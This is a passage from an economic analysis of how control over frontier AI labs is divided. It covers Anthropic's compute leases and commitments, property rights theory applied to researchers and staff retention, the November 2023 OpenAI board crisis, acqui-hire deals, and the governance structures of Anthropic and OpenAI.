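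SpaceX's dependence has grown since then. One unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of its revenue in the third quarter, about $5.03 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the customer was Anthropic. Google pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, so replacing Anthropic's $3.1 billion would take more than three further customers of that size. SpaceX might find them during a chip shortage, but 90 days is a short time to do so.

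A company that rents chips to a rival has an extra reason to take them back. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chips add $6 billion a month to Anthropic's earnings and that SpaceX could rent them to somebody else for $2 billion. Renting to Anthropic then creates an extra $4 billion, and if the companies split that equally, the rent is $4 billion, which is SpaceX's $2 billion alternative plus half the gain. Now suppose that losing the chips would send some of Anthropic's customers to Grok, and that this would be worth $1 billion a month to SpaceX. SpaceX could then get $3 billion without Anthropic, so the rent would rise to $4.5 billion. If those customers were worth more than $4 billion to SpaceX, no rent would suit both companies, and SpaceX would take the chips back.

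So far SpaceX seems to value the rent more than its own use of the chips. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that these two companies now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as Grok Imagine. Musk also warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting chips. A breakthrough with Grok could change SpaceX's priorities, and once the first notice dates had passed, it could reclaim the chips on 90 days' notice.

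### Work that pays off at only one data center

A short lease also discourages the tenant from investing in work that is useful only at that site. Suppose Anthropic's engineers could adapt its software to Colossus and save $30 million a month, or $1.08 billion over three years, but the changes would be worthless elsewhere. Only the first six months are guaranteed, and after that SpaceX could threaten to give notice unless Anthropic paid more. If SpaceX captured half of the later savings, Anthropic would keep $180 million from the first six months and $450 million from the rest. It would then turn down any project costing more than $630 million, even though one costing $700 million would leave the two companies better off overall.

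This danger is probably modest at Colossus, because the site uses Nvidia chips that Anthropic can also rent elsewhere. Much of what Anthropic's engineers learn there should be useful in other data centers. The company has also spent years on software that distributes its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Unlike a relationship-specific investment, this software makes it easier to leave any single supplier.

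Anthropic's promises to its own customers may bind it more tightly. If it has sold services that need the rented chips, it can't withdraw those services in 90 days without damage. The company renting out the chips could exploit this even if the chips were standard, as long as nobody else had enough to spare.

SpaceX also takes a risk, since Anthropic can leave it with unused machines. It appears to offer the same exit terms to most tenants. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) describes a deal with Reflection, another AI developer, that either side can end with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic pays for this flexibility, and told investors that short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts.

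### Nine hundred billion dollars of commitments

As of November 10, when it amended its filing, Anthropic had promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on compute and supporting infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Lower totals, such as Forlini's $542 billion to $567 billion, come from the first public version of the filing.

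*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) takes the minimum payments to the three largest cloud companies from the November 2 version of the filing. The table also includes SpaceX, for which Anthropic gives a maximum rather than a minimum.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
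| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only for a breach by Microsoft or for capacity not yet delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | It can leave on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

The three cloud companies' minimums make up about 31 percent of the total at that date. Anthropic expects to buy another $125 billion to $150 billion of computing capacity on Google's own chips between 2028 and 2031. It also has agreements with smaller cloud companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, found up to $86 billion for two of them, Nscale and Lambda, in an October draft of the filing.

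The long contracts protect both sides from hold-up. A cloud company can build a data center knowing that Anthropic must pay for it, and Anthropic knows that the supplier can't simply end the contract when chips become scarce. In exchange, Anthropic gives up the threat of leaving, which might have helped it in disputes over matters the contract doesn't cover.

### Do several suppliers protect a lab?

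Having several suppliers helps a lab most if it can do without any one of them. In the earlier example with two cloud companies, an extra unit of the lab's work was worth 10 with chips and nothing without them. With four suppliers, the lab could expect to keep 8 of the 10 if any one supplier could provide all its chips, but only 2 if it needed all four.

Anthropic is somewhere between these extremes. Its software lets it replace one company's chips with another's, and losing one supplier would shrink its business without closing it. But Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its long-term capacity, so its other suppliers may have little to spare when it most needs an alternative.

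Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic warns that they may put their own computing needs first. Their investments in Anthropic give them some interest in its success, but the effect is probably small. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon has capped its stake at 12 percent. At that level, if Amazon extracted an extra $1 billion from Anthropic, it would lose at most about $120 million through its shares.

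Suppliers can also fail at the same time. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or premises, or can be terminated. For instance, $34.9 billion of Lambda's agreement ends unless Lambda secures a lease on a building. If lenders stopped financing data centers, several of these suppliers could fall short together, and having many of them would help Anthropic much less.

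### What SpaceX's exit would remove

The published figures show spending, not chips, so they allow only a rough estimate of how much capacity Anthropic would lose if SpaceX left. Dividing $120.5 billion by the $900.9 billion total gives about 13 percent, but this compares at most a few years of rent with commitments that run to 2045.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute, of which $5.0 billion was for short-term compute. SpaceX received about $5 billion from its largest customer. If that customer was Anthropic, as Bloomberg reported, SpaceX accounted for roughly half of Anthropic's compute spending. Its share of capacity must have been smaller, since short-term compute costs more. SpaceX provided about 41 percent of the capacity if it charged one and a half times as much per unit as the other suppliers, and about 34 percent if it charged twice as much.

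SpaceX's share should be lower in 2027, because other suppliers are delivering more. At the full rate, a year of SpaceX's compute costs $37.2 billion. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's commitments to other suppliers, including conditional ones, come to about $50 billion for the year to September 2027. SpaceX would then account for about 43 percent of spending and, at the same two price ratios, between 27 and 33 percent of capacity. These percentages would be too high if Anthropic bought more than its minimums from the other suppliers.

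If the SpaceX lease ended in the spring of 2027, Anthropic might lose between a quarter and a third of its computing power. The harm would depend on who ended the lease. Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors expects SpaceX to be the first supplier it drops. Anthropic would wait until the replacements were running, but SpaceX might end the lease sooner. Nearly all the spending on the conditional agreements comes after September 2027, months after SpaceX could first give notice.

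### Leasing for longer, or owning

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on competitors through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Forlini describes it as essentially setting up its own data centers, but Anthropic will not own them. Partners will secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment for five years for $125.2 billion before interest. If chips lose value as quickly as in the earlier example, a lease of that length gives Anthropic most of what an owner would have. But the equipment's owner would still decide anything the leases left open.

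Lack of money only partly explains the decision not to buy. Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to buy many chips but far less than its total commitments. Rijo reports that Anthropic is financing chip rent with up to $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom, at 9 percent interest.

Risk is another reason to rent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. He plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what he thinks possible, so that Anthropic can still pay if demand is lower than expected. A lab that owns its chips bears the loss if they sit idle, whereas a lab that can end its lease on 90 days' notice can leave most of that loss to the landlord. The basic property rights model leaves out this kind of risk,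 so it may make owning look better than it is.

Google and SpaceX both develop models and own data centers. A lasting chip shortage would give Anthropic more reason to own data centers too, because it could no longer count on moving its models to another company's chips. A chip glut would give it less reason to do so.

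## Can anyone own control over the staff?

Anthropic could buy its data centers, but it cannot buy its researchers. A researcher who has signed an employment contract can still quit, and a court won't order her to keep working. Economists call this the inalienability of human capital, meaning that people cannot permanently hand over control of their skills.

Hart and Moore worked out one consequence in a 1994 paper on debt. Suppose a company earns 100 with its founder, but its lenders could get only 40 by seizing its assets and running them without her. However much she has borrowed, she can threaten to leave unless they settle for 40. If they foresee this, they will lend no more than 40. A lab's investors have a similar worry, because some of the value they are paying for depends on staff who can resign.

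### Why an employee obeys

According to Hart and Moore, employees obey an owner because they need assets the owner controls. An AI researcher who refuses an instruction can lose access to the lab's chips, code and models, while the lab loses one researcher. Hart and Moore add that following instructions can be an investment, since it may show the boss that a worker is able or loyal.

This kind of control is only as strong as the staff's need for the assets. Hart and Moore doubt that authority means much in a firm without nonhuman assets, because the boss would have nothing to exclude anyone from.

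It also works best when employees leave one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab earns 100. If one employee leaves, colleagues cover most of her work and the lab loses only 0.02. She can bargain for half of that, so 700 employees bargaining separately get 7 in total. If the same 700 left together, the lab would earn only 10. By threatening to do so, they can demand half of the 90 it would lose, which is 45, even if they have nowhere else to go.

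### Power through access

The economists Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that people can gain power without owning anything if they have access to a critical resource, which can be a machine, an idea or a person. An employee with access can learn skills that make the resource more productive. Once the firm needs those skills, her right to quit gives her much more bargaining power than it did when she arrived.

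Rajan and Zingales offer two reasons why a firm may do better to give people access than ownership. An owner has power whether or not he invests in the right skills, but someone with only access has to invest in them to gain it. Ownership can also discourage people from specializing, because tailoring an asset to one use may lower its value in others.

For example, suppose a researcher owns a model that would be worth 100 in a partnership with a lab and 60 elsewhere. If she tailored it to the lab, it would be worth 110 there but only 30 elsewhere. Under the usual split she gets half the sum of the two values, which is 80 if she leaves the model as it is and 70 if she tailors it, so she leaves it alone. Now suppose the lab owns the model and lets her work on it. The lab can earn 100 if she learns no special skills and 110 if she does. She gets 5 if she learns them and nothing if she doesn't,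 so she learns them if they cost her less than 5.

Giving people access is risky for the firm, since they can take what they learn to a competitor. In a 2001 paper, Rajan and Zingales studied a founder who has to limit how many managers get close to the firm's critical resource, because they might take the business for themselves. AI labs face this choice too. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had restricted discussion of one model under development to staff cleared for that project. Such a rule limits how many people can take the method to a rival, but also how many learn to improve it.

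### November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive. It had the legal right to, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, who had quit in protest, and OpenAI's staff were signing a letter that threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* reports that 700 of the 770 employees made the threat. Late on Tuesday, the board agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had fired him left.

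The board controlled the company that owned the weights, and it could have dismissed any employee. By Hart and Moore's account, the staff would therefore have tried to please it. But Microsoft could offer them much of what they needed for their work. It owned the data centers OpenAI ran on. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut the company off from its servers. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the rights to continue the work alone if OpenAI disappeared.

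The employees could therefore leave the models' owner and still have access to the models. This would be like the chef and the skipper in Hart and Moore's yacht example being able to leave on an exact copy of the yacht.

In the numerical example, 700 employees with no other job offers could demand 45. If another company offers them jobs worth 60 in total, they can demand 75, which is the 60 plus half of the remaining 30. A start-up with no chips and no licence could not have offered nearly as much, because the staff would have had to find computing power and train new models before resuming their work.

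### Was the threat real?

Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing a letter was easy, and once most of their colleagues had signed, the others risked being left behind in an empty company. Business Insider reported the following month that many employees had not wanted to work for Microsoft. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* questions whether Microsoft ever meant to hire them, since it already had its licence and its power over OpenAI's computing, and could avoid an employer's legal responsibilities by not hiring them. But the threat could work even if the board didn't believe that all 700 would leave, because losing even half of them might have ruined the company.

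Another explanation is that employees had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of the board's concerns. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors in a sale that valued OpenAI at $80 billion when it closed in February 2024, up from $29 billion the year before. *Amoral Drift* reports that after Altman's dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of such sales and considering valuing their stakes at zero.

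The share sale also affected how believable the threat was. Normally, valuable shares give employees a reason to stay. If they thought the dismissal had made their shares worthless, they had much less to lose by leaving. Microsoft's technology chief also publicly promised to match their pay. So by firing Altman, the board may have weakened the employees' main reason to stay.

These explanations are compatible but incomplete. The shares help explain why employees wanted Altman back, and Microsoft's offer helps explain why the board had to take them seriously. The board also gave the staff hardly any reasons for its decision, and many employees were loyal to Altman. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted for the dismissal, and he said publicly that he wanted to reunite the company.

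*Amoral Drift* calls employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's profits "superstakeholders." OpenAI had protected its board against ordinary shareholders, who can vote or sue, but had no comparable protection against people who owned a share of the profits and could also stop the work. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors may have made OpenAI less safe, since some of its most safety-minded researchers later left. They name Sutskever and Mira Murati, who was briefly interim chief executive during the crisis. Both later founded competitors.

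Investors valued Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, at a reported $32 billion in April 2025, when it had about 20 employees and no product. Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. Investors were betting on what a few people could build once they had computing power. This suggests that a well-known researcher no longer needs a particular lab's assets as much as Hart and Moore's workers need the yacht, because investors will pay for other assets.

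### Hiring the people and licensing the rest

Since 2024, large technology companies have repeatedly done what Microsoft offered to do in November 2023. They hire an AI company's leaders and many of its researchers, pay to license its technology, and leave its existing shareholders owning the company. The prices below come from press reports.

| Company | Hired by | Payment | Who left | What became of the rest |
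|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | Microsoft, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two of its founders and most of about 70 staff | Turned from its consumer chatbot to business customers |
| Character.AI | Google, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Kept its chatbot app but gave up training its own large models |
| Windsurf | Google, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Its chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff in all | Cognition, another coding company, bought it three days later |

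The Windsurf deals give the clearest idea of what a company is worth without its leading people. OpenAI had agreed to buy the whole company for about $3 billion, but the deal lapsed, reportedly in part because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology might have extended to Windsurf's. Google then paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire about 40 of its staff. Cognition reportedly paid about $250 million for the rest, including the brand, the product, most of the staff and a business with $82 million in annual revenue.

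The difference between those prices overstates the value of the people. Google's payment also covered the licence, and Cognition bought a company that had just lost its leaders and had only a weekend to find a buyer. Even so, in Hart and Moore's terms, much of Windsurf's value seems to have depended on people its shareholders did not own.

Even if nobody can own the staff, the researchers' old company still had some power over them when they left. It owned the code and models they had been working on, and it could sue if they used its secrets elsewhere. This gave Google and Microsoft a reason to pay the shareholders instead of only offering each researcher a job. Of Microsoft's $650 million, about $620 million was reportedly for the licence and $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to take legal action over the hiring. According to TechCrunch, about half of Google's $2.4 billion went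 to Windsurf's investors and half to the people Google hired, or roughly $30 million each. The investors' half is a rough measure of what their legal rights were worth in the bargaining.

Buyers may also have hoped to avoid merger review, which can take many months. But in September 2024 Britain's competition authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, counted as a merger under British law. It then cleared the deal because it saw no serious threat to competition.

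These deals can be hard on employees whom the buyer doesn't want. Hart and Moore showed that a worker loses bargaining power when he still needs his old boss but somebody else controls the assets. At Windsurf, the boss left with the buyer, and the remaining staff stayed with the product. Some of them reportedly stood to receive nothing until Cognition promised everyone a share of the price it paid. Employees elsewhere who fear the same outcome have less reason to accept shares instead of salary, or to spend years learning one company's systems.

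### What the law lets a lab hold

Most frontier AI labs in the United States have their headquarters in California, where the law voids contracts that stop people from working for a competitor. The rule dates from 1872, and since 2024 it has expressly applied even if an employee signed the contract in another state. The law makes an exception for people who sell their business, so a company that buys a start-up outright can usually stop the founders from competing with it for a while.

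Employers elsewhere have more power. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year after leaving, on full pay. A year is a long time in AI research, where knowledge goes out of date quickly.

Under the property rights theory, a non-compete clause gives an employee less reason to invest in her skills, because she cannot use them elsewhere, but it makes it safer for her employer to pay for her training. Hawaii banned non-compete agreements for technology workers in 2015, and Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found that moves between employers rose by about 11 percent and the pay of new hires by about 4 percent. This supports the view that non-competes weaken workers' outside options, though Hawaii's technology sector is very different from San Francisco's.

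Trade secret law lets a researcher use her general skill at a new job, but not her old employer's confidential methods or files. Violations are easiest to prove when someone has copied files. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused an engineer of downloading about 14,000 documents before he left to found a company that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Proving that someone has used what she remembers, such as which experiments failed, is much harder. California's courts also refuse to keep people out of a job merely because they would inevitably draw on an old employer's secrets there.

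Anthropic's founding shows how much a lab can lawfully lose when staff leave. Four of Anthropic's seven founders had helped write the paper on scaling laws, which describes how language models improve as developers add computing power, data and parameters. *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) points out that they left OpenAI ten months after publishing it. Dario Amodei left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually joined him, according to Contrary Research. OpenAI kept the GPT-3 weights and its supply of computing power from Microsoft, but it had no claim on the published idea or on its former employees' confidence that the idea would work.

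Some labs have tried to control what people say after they leave. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice within days. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, alleges that Anthropic put concealed clauses of this kind in severance agreements and stopped only after the criticism of OpenAI. Such promises can protect a lab's reputation, but they do not prevent employees from leaving.

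### Paying people to stay

To keep staff, labs rely mainly on shares that employees earn gradually, usually over four years. A researcher who receives $4 million in shares on those terms gives up $3 million if she leaves after a year, or $9 million if the share price has tripled. A rival can still hire her by making up the loss, so unearned shares make her more expensive to hire but can't stop her from leaving.

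In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory. Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Amodei said Anthropic would not match individual offers because it would be unfair to pay people more just for being picked by Meta. Some of Meta's recruits left within weeks, including two who went back to OpenAI.

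Retention already differed a lot between labs before this. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. That means losing about 11 percent of staff a year at Anthropic and 18 percent at OpenAI. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Meta had far more money of its own than Anthropic or OpenAI but the lowest retention of the four, so pay can't be the only thing that keeps people at a lab. Anthropic was also younger and growing faster, which may have given people reasons to stay that won't last.

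Thinking Machines Lab lost three of its founders within a year of its launch. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The company could buy chips with the $2 billion it had raised, but the money could not keep the founders from leaving. Competition has also weakened the conditions attached to shares. New employees at many start-ups earn no shares until they have stayed for a year. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI cut this period to six months in 2025 and dropped it that December. The change made it easier for people to join and to leave.

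Hale (2026) reports in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* that by late 2026 Anthropic's staff were costing it over $100,000 per person per month, or more than $1.2 million a year. In the theory's terms, employees are collecting part of the value that their work creates with Anthropic's models and chips, because they could work at other labs that have models and chips too.

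Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public could further weaken its hold on staff. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that a listing could let employees sell the equity they have earned. They would keep that equity even if they left, and some would be rich enough to stop working or start a lab of their own. Unearned shares would still give them a reason to stay, but a market price would make those shares easier to value, both for the employee and for a rival offering to replace the shares.

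*Amoral Drift* suggests using shares to influence what staff want, as well as whether they stay. A lab could award more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. But whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. The awards also usually cover about three years, while some dangers might appear only much later. Labs and their partners have the same difficulty with AGI clauses, because a contract can reward only what somebody can verify.

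Anthropic has also given its staff some formal power. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders, with votes on certain limited matters and no claim on profits. This separates the employees' votes from their income, just as Hart and Moore distinguish control from profits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Employees would have some power even without those votes. Hobart remarks that a majority owner has control only in a legal sense, because it is hard to make people do what they don't want to do.

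The prospectus describes some of this dependence on people as a risk to investors. Amodei's reputation is among the risks it lists, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Mowshowitz titles a section of his commentary "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People," adapting a slogan that OpenAI's employees posted during the November 2023 crisis. But the prospectus also discloses that Anthropic's models write a growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, so the company may come to depend less on its researchers.

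## Who exercises the owner's rights inside the company?

Researchers can refuse an instruction, but only the company has the legal right to decide what happens to its weights. The basic property rights model treats an owner as one person who decides and acts, but a corporation needs people to do this for it. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both Delaware corporations. Delaware law puts a corporation's business under its directors, who leave most decisions to the chief executive. Shareholders elect the directors and vote on a few large matters, such as mergers.

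A company's charter is an incomplete contract too. It lists the matters on which shareholders vote and leaves nearly everything else to the board. The board therefore holds the residual control right when a lab faces a decision that nobody foresaw, and whoever can elect or remove directors holds it indirectly. Someone who can only replace directors has to learn of the problem, find new directors and wait for them to meet, and the company may already have acted by then.

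### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. In the paper's model, a boss has formal authority to choose among many projects, some of them disastrous. If he doesn't know which ones are bad, he won't pick one himself, but he will approve a better-informed subordinate's proposal if their interests overlap enough to make it a better bet than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority, although the boss could overrule him at any time.

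Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab's board has a 20 percent chance of working out for itself what to do with a new model, and the chief executive has an 80 percent chance. The board makes its own choice 20 percent of the time. The chief executive gets his way 64 percent of the time, when he knows what to do and the board does not. In the other 16 percent of cases, neither knows enough to act.

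A more watchful board gains real authority, but it also gives the chief executive less reason to find things out, because his knowledge gets him his way only when the board has none. In the model,

subordinate's marginal return on effort = (1 − boss's chance of knowing) × subordinate's gain from getting his way.

If the board raises its own chance of knowing what to do to 60 percent, this return halves. Under a simple model of effort, the chief executive's chance then falls from 80 to 40 percent, and the chance that at least one of them knows what to do falls from 84 to 76 percent.

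The extra supervision is worthwhile only when the board and the chief executive disagree enough. If the chief executive's favorite option gives the board 90 percent of what its own favorite would, the watchful board gets 74 percent of its ideal result on average and the passive one gets 78 percent. If his option gives the board only half, the watchful board gets 68 percent and the passive one gets 52 percent. A board that protects a mission has the most to do when its interests diverge from the chief executive's, which is also when close supervision helps.

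Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded, when a decision is urgent, and when there are several bosses. All three conditions would probably hold at a lab whose newest model had surprised everyone. But Aghion and Tirole also assume that nothing happens until the boss approves a project, which fits a lab badly. Researchers have to run an AI model to find out how capable it is, so a board that knows nothing about the model has in effect allowed them to run it.

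### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its October prospectus describes five classes of shares, which separate voting rights from profits more thoroughly than most companies' shares do.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
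| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can fill those seats by themselves. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that new shares cannot dilute the founders' 50.1 percent of the vote. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Rijo found in the filing's exhibits that two charities have irrevocably given Dario Amodei the votes of their shares, so he might have somewhat more influence than the other founders in such a deadlock.

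Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, their shares make up roughly 10 percent of the company, which would fall to about 2 percent once they gave away the 80 percent they have pledged. Each would still have about $4 billion at the November 20 share price. But if they held back a profitable model, other people would bear at least 90 percent of the cost.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) puts Amazon's stake in Anthropic at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, and says neither has a general vote. They can put pressure on Anthropic through their contracts to supply chips and money, but not through their shares.

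The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, four of which were filled at the time of the final prospectus. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Before appointing anyone, they must notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

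The trustees may be good judges of character and policy, but none of them is an AI researcher. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trustees would find it hard to work out for themselves what to do with a surprising model, and at least two of them also run other organizations.

The trust's formal powers are also narrower than the label "controller" suggests. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence both by choosing directors and giving advice. A Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can also block important decisions. Both descriptions could be right if the trust can block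 only the decisions on a list, but a list would not cover a decision nobody foresaw.

The trust could appoint a majority of the board, but its appointees have not always made up a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted six directors on October 7, only three of them trust appointees, because one of the trust's four seats had been empty since May. The charter in force at the time, before the share sale, let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the three trust appointees had voted to pause a model and the other three to keep running it, Amodei, the chief executive, would have decided.

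With all four seats filled, the trust's directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. They could not remove him from the board, because the founders control his seat.

### Overruling the trust, and outliving the founders

Before the share sale, a large enough majority of stockholders could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had appointed, a power Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. The charter that loops examined did not include this power. It let the trust's special shares become ordinary ones only with the trust's consent, so loops inferred that the power was in the separate trust agreement.

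The founders now have a majority of the general vote. If they still need the employees' votes to overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus implies, the rules must require either a larger majority or a separate vote of the employees' shares. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employee shares as planned tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

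This power is much slower to use than an order to restart a model. If overruling the trust still means abolishing it, the founders and employees would first have to organize a vote, then replace directors. The power probably works mostly as a threat, because trustees who know that founders and staff can remove them have a reason to choose directors acceptable to both. Employees' votes also give them a different source of power from that of OpenAI's staff in November 2023, which came from their readiness to leave for Microsoft. Rijo reports that Anthropic employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, so they can't leave for a rival and still vote against the trust.

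The founders' special share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days, which would require five of them to leave. The Class A shareholders would then control the general vote, which would still elect only a minority of directors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Outsiders would also find it harder to change the board quickly. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL, explains that the board would be split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would come up each year. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't support its mission acquires the trust's share. In that case, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these leave a lot of room for judgment because they require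 directors to balance profit against the mission and the interests of people the company affects.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI has a simpler chain of control. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 percent of the commercial company and can appoint and remove all of its directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces this power to a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed both to accept the restructuring plan.

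Under the memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can even halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. According to Fried and Reiter, the company's directors must also ignore investors' interests entirely on questions of safety and security. The attorneys general do not decide what to do with any particular model, but their involvement makes it harder for OpenAI to drop these arrangements when they become expensive. Their wider legal powers fall under government intervention.

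Largely the same people sit on both boards, which is the weak point. Fried and Reiter found that the Foundation had appointed all but one of its own directors to the company's board. A power to remove directors does little if the people who hold it would have to remove themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement is stronger than earlier proposals but worries that these directors will find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

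OpenAI has tried to create some distance between the Foundation's board and the company's. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Both can judge technical evidence themselves, so the Foundation should have more real authority than Anthropic's trust could get from trustees with similar formal powers but less expertise.

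Ordinarily, however, the decision starts with management. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of staff assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can step in, but it will do so only if it knows enough to see a need.

### Do guardians protect a mission?

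Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who choose their own successors. Critics usually expect such guardians to do too little to defend the mission. They get no personal reward for defending it, and founders, investors and staff with shares all press them to give way. Fried and Reiter think guardians may also do too much, because they don't answer to investors and lose no money when the company does.

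The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 these directors announced, against Unilever's wishes, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, several US states' funds withdrew their investments, and Unilever lost billions in market value. The directors had wanted to end the licensee's sales, but their decision led Unilever in 2022 to give the licensee everything it needed to permanently sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

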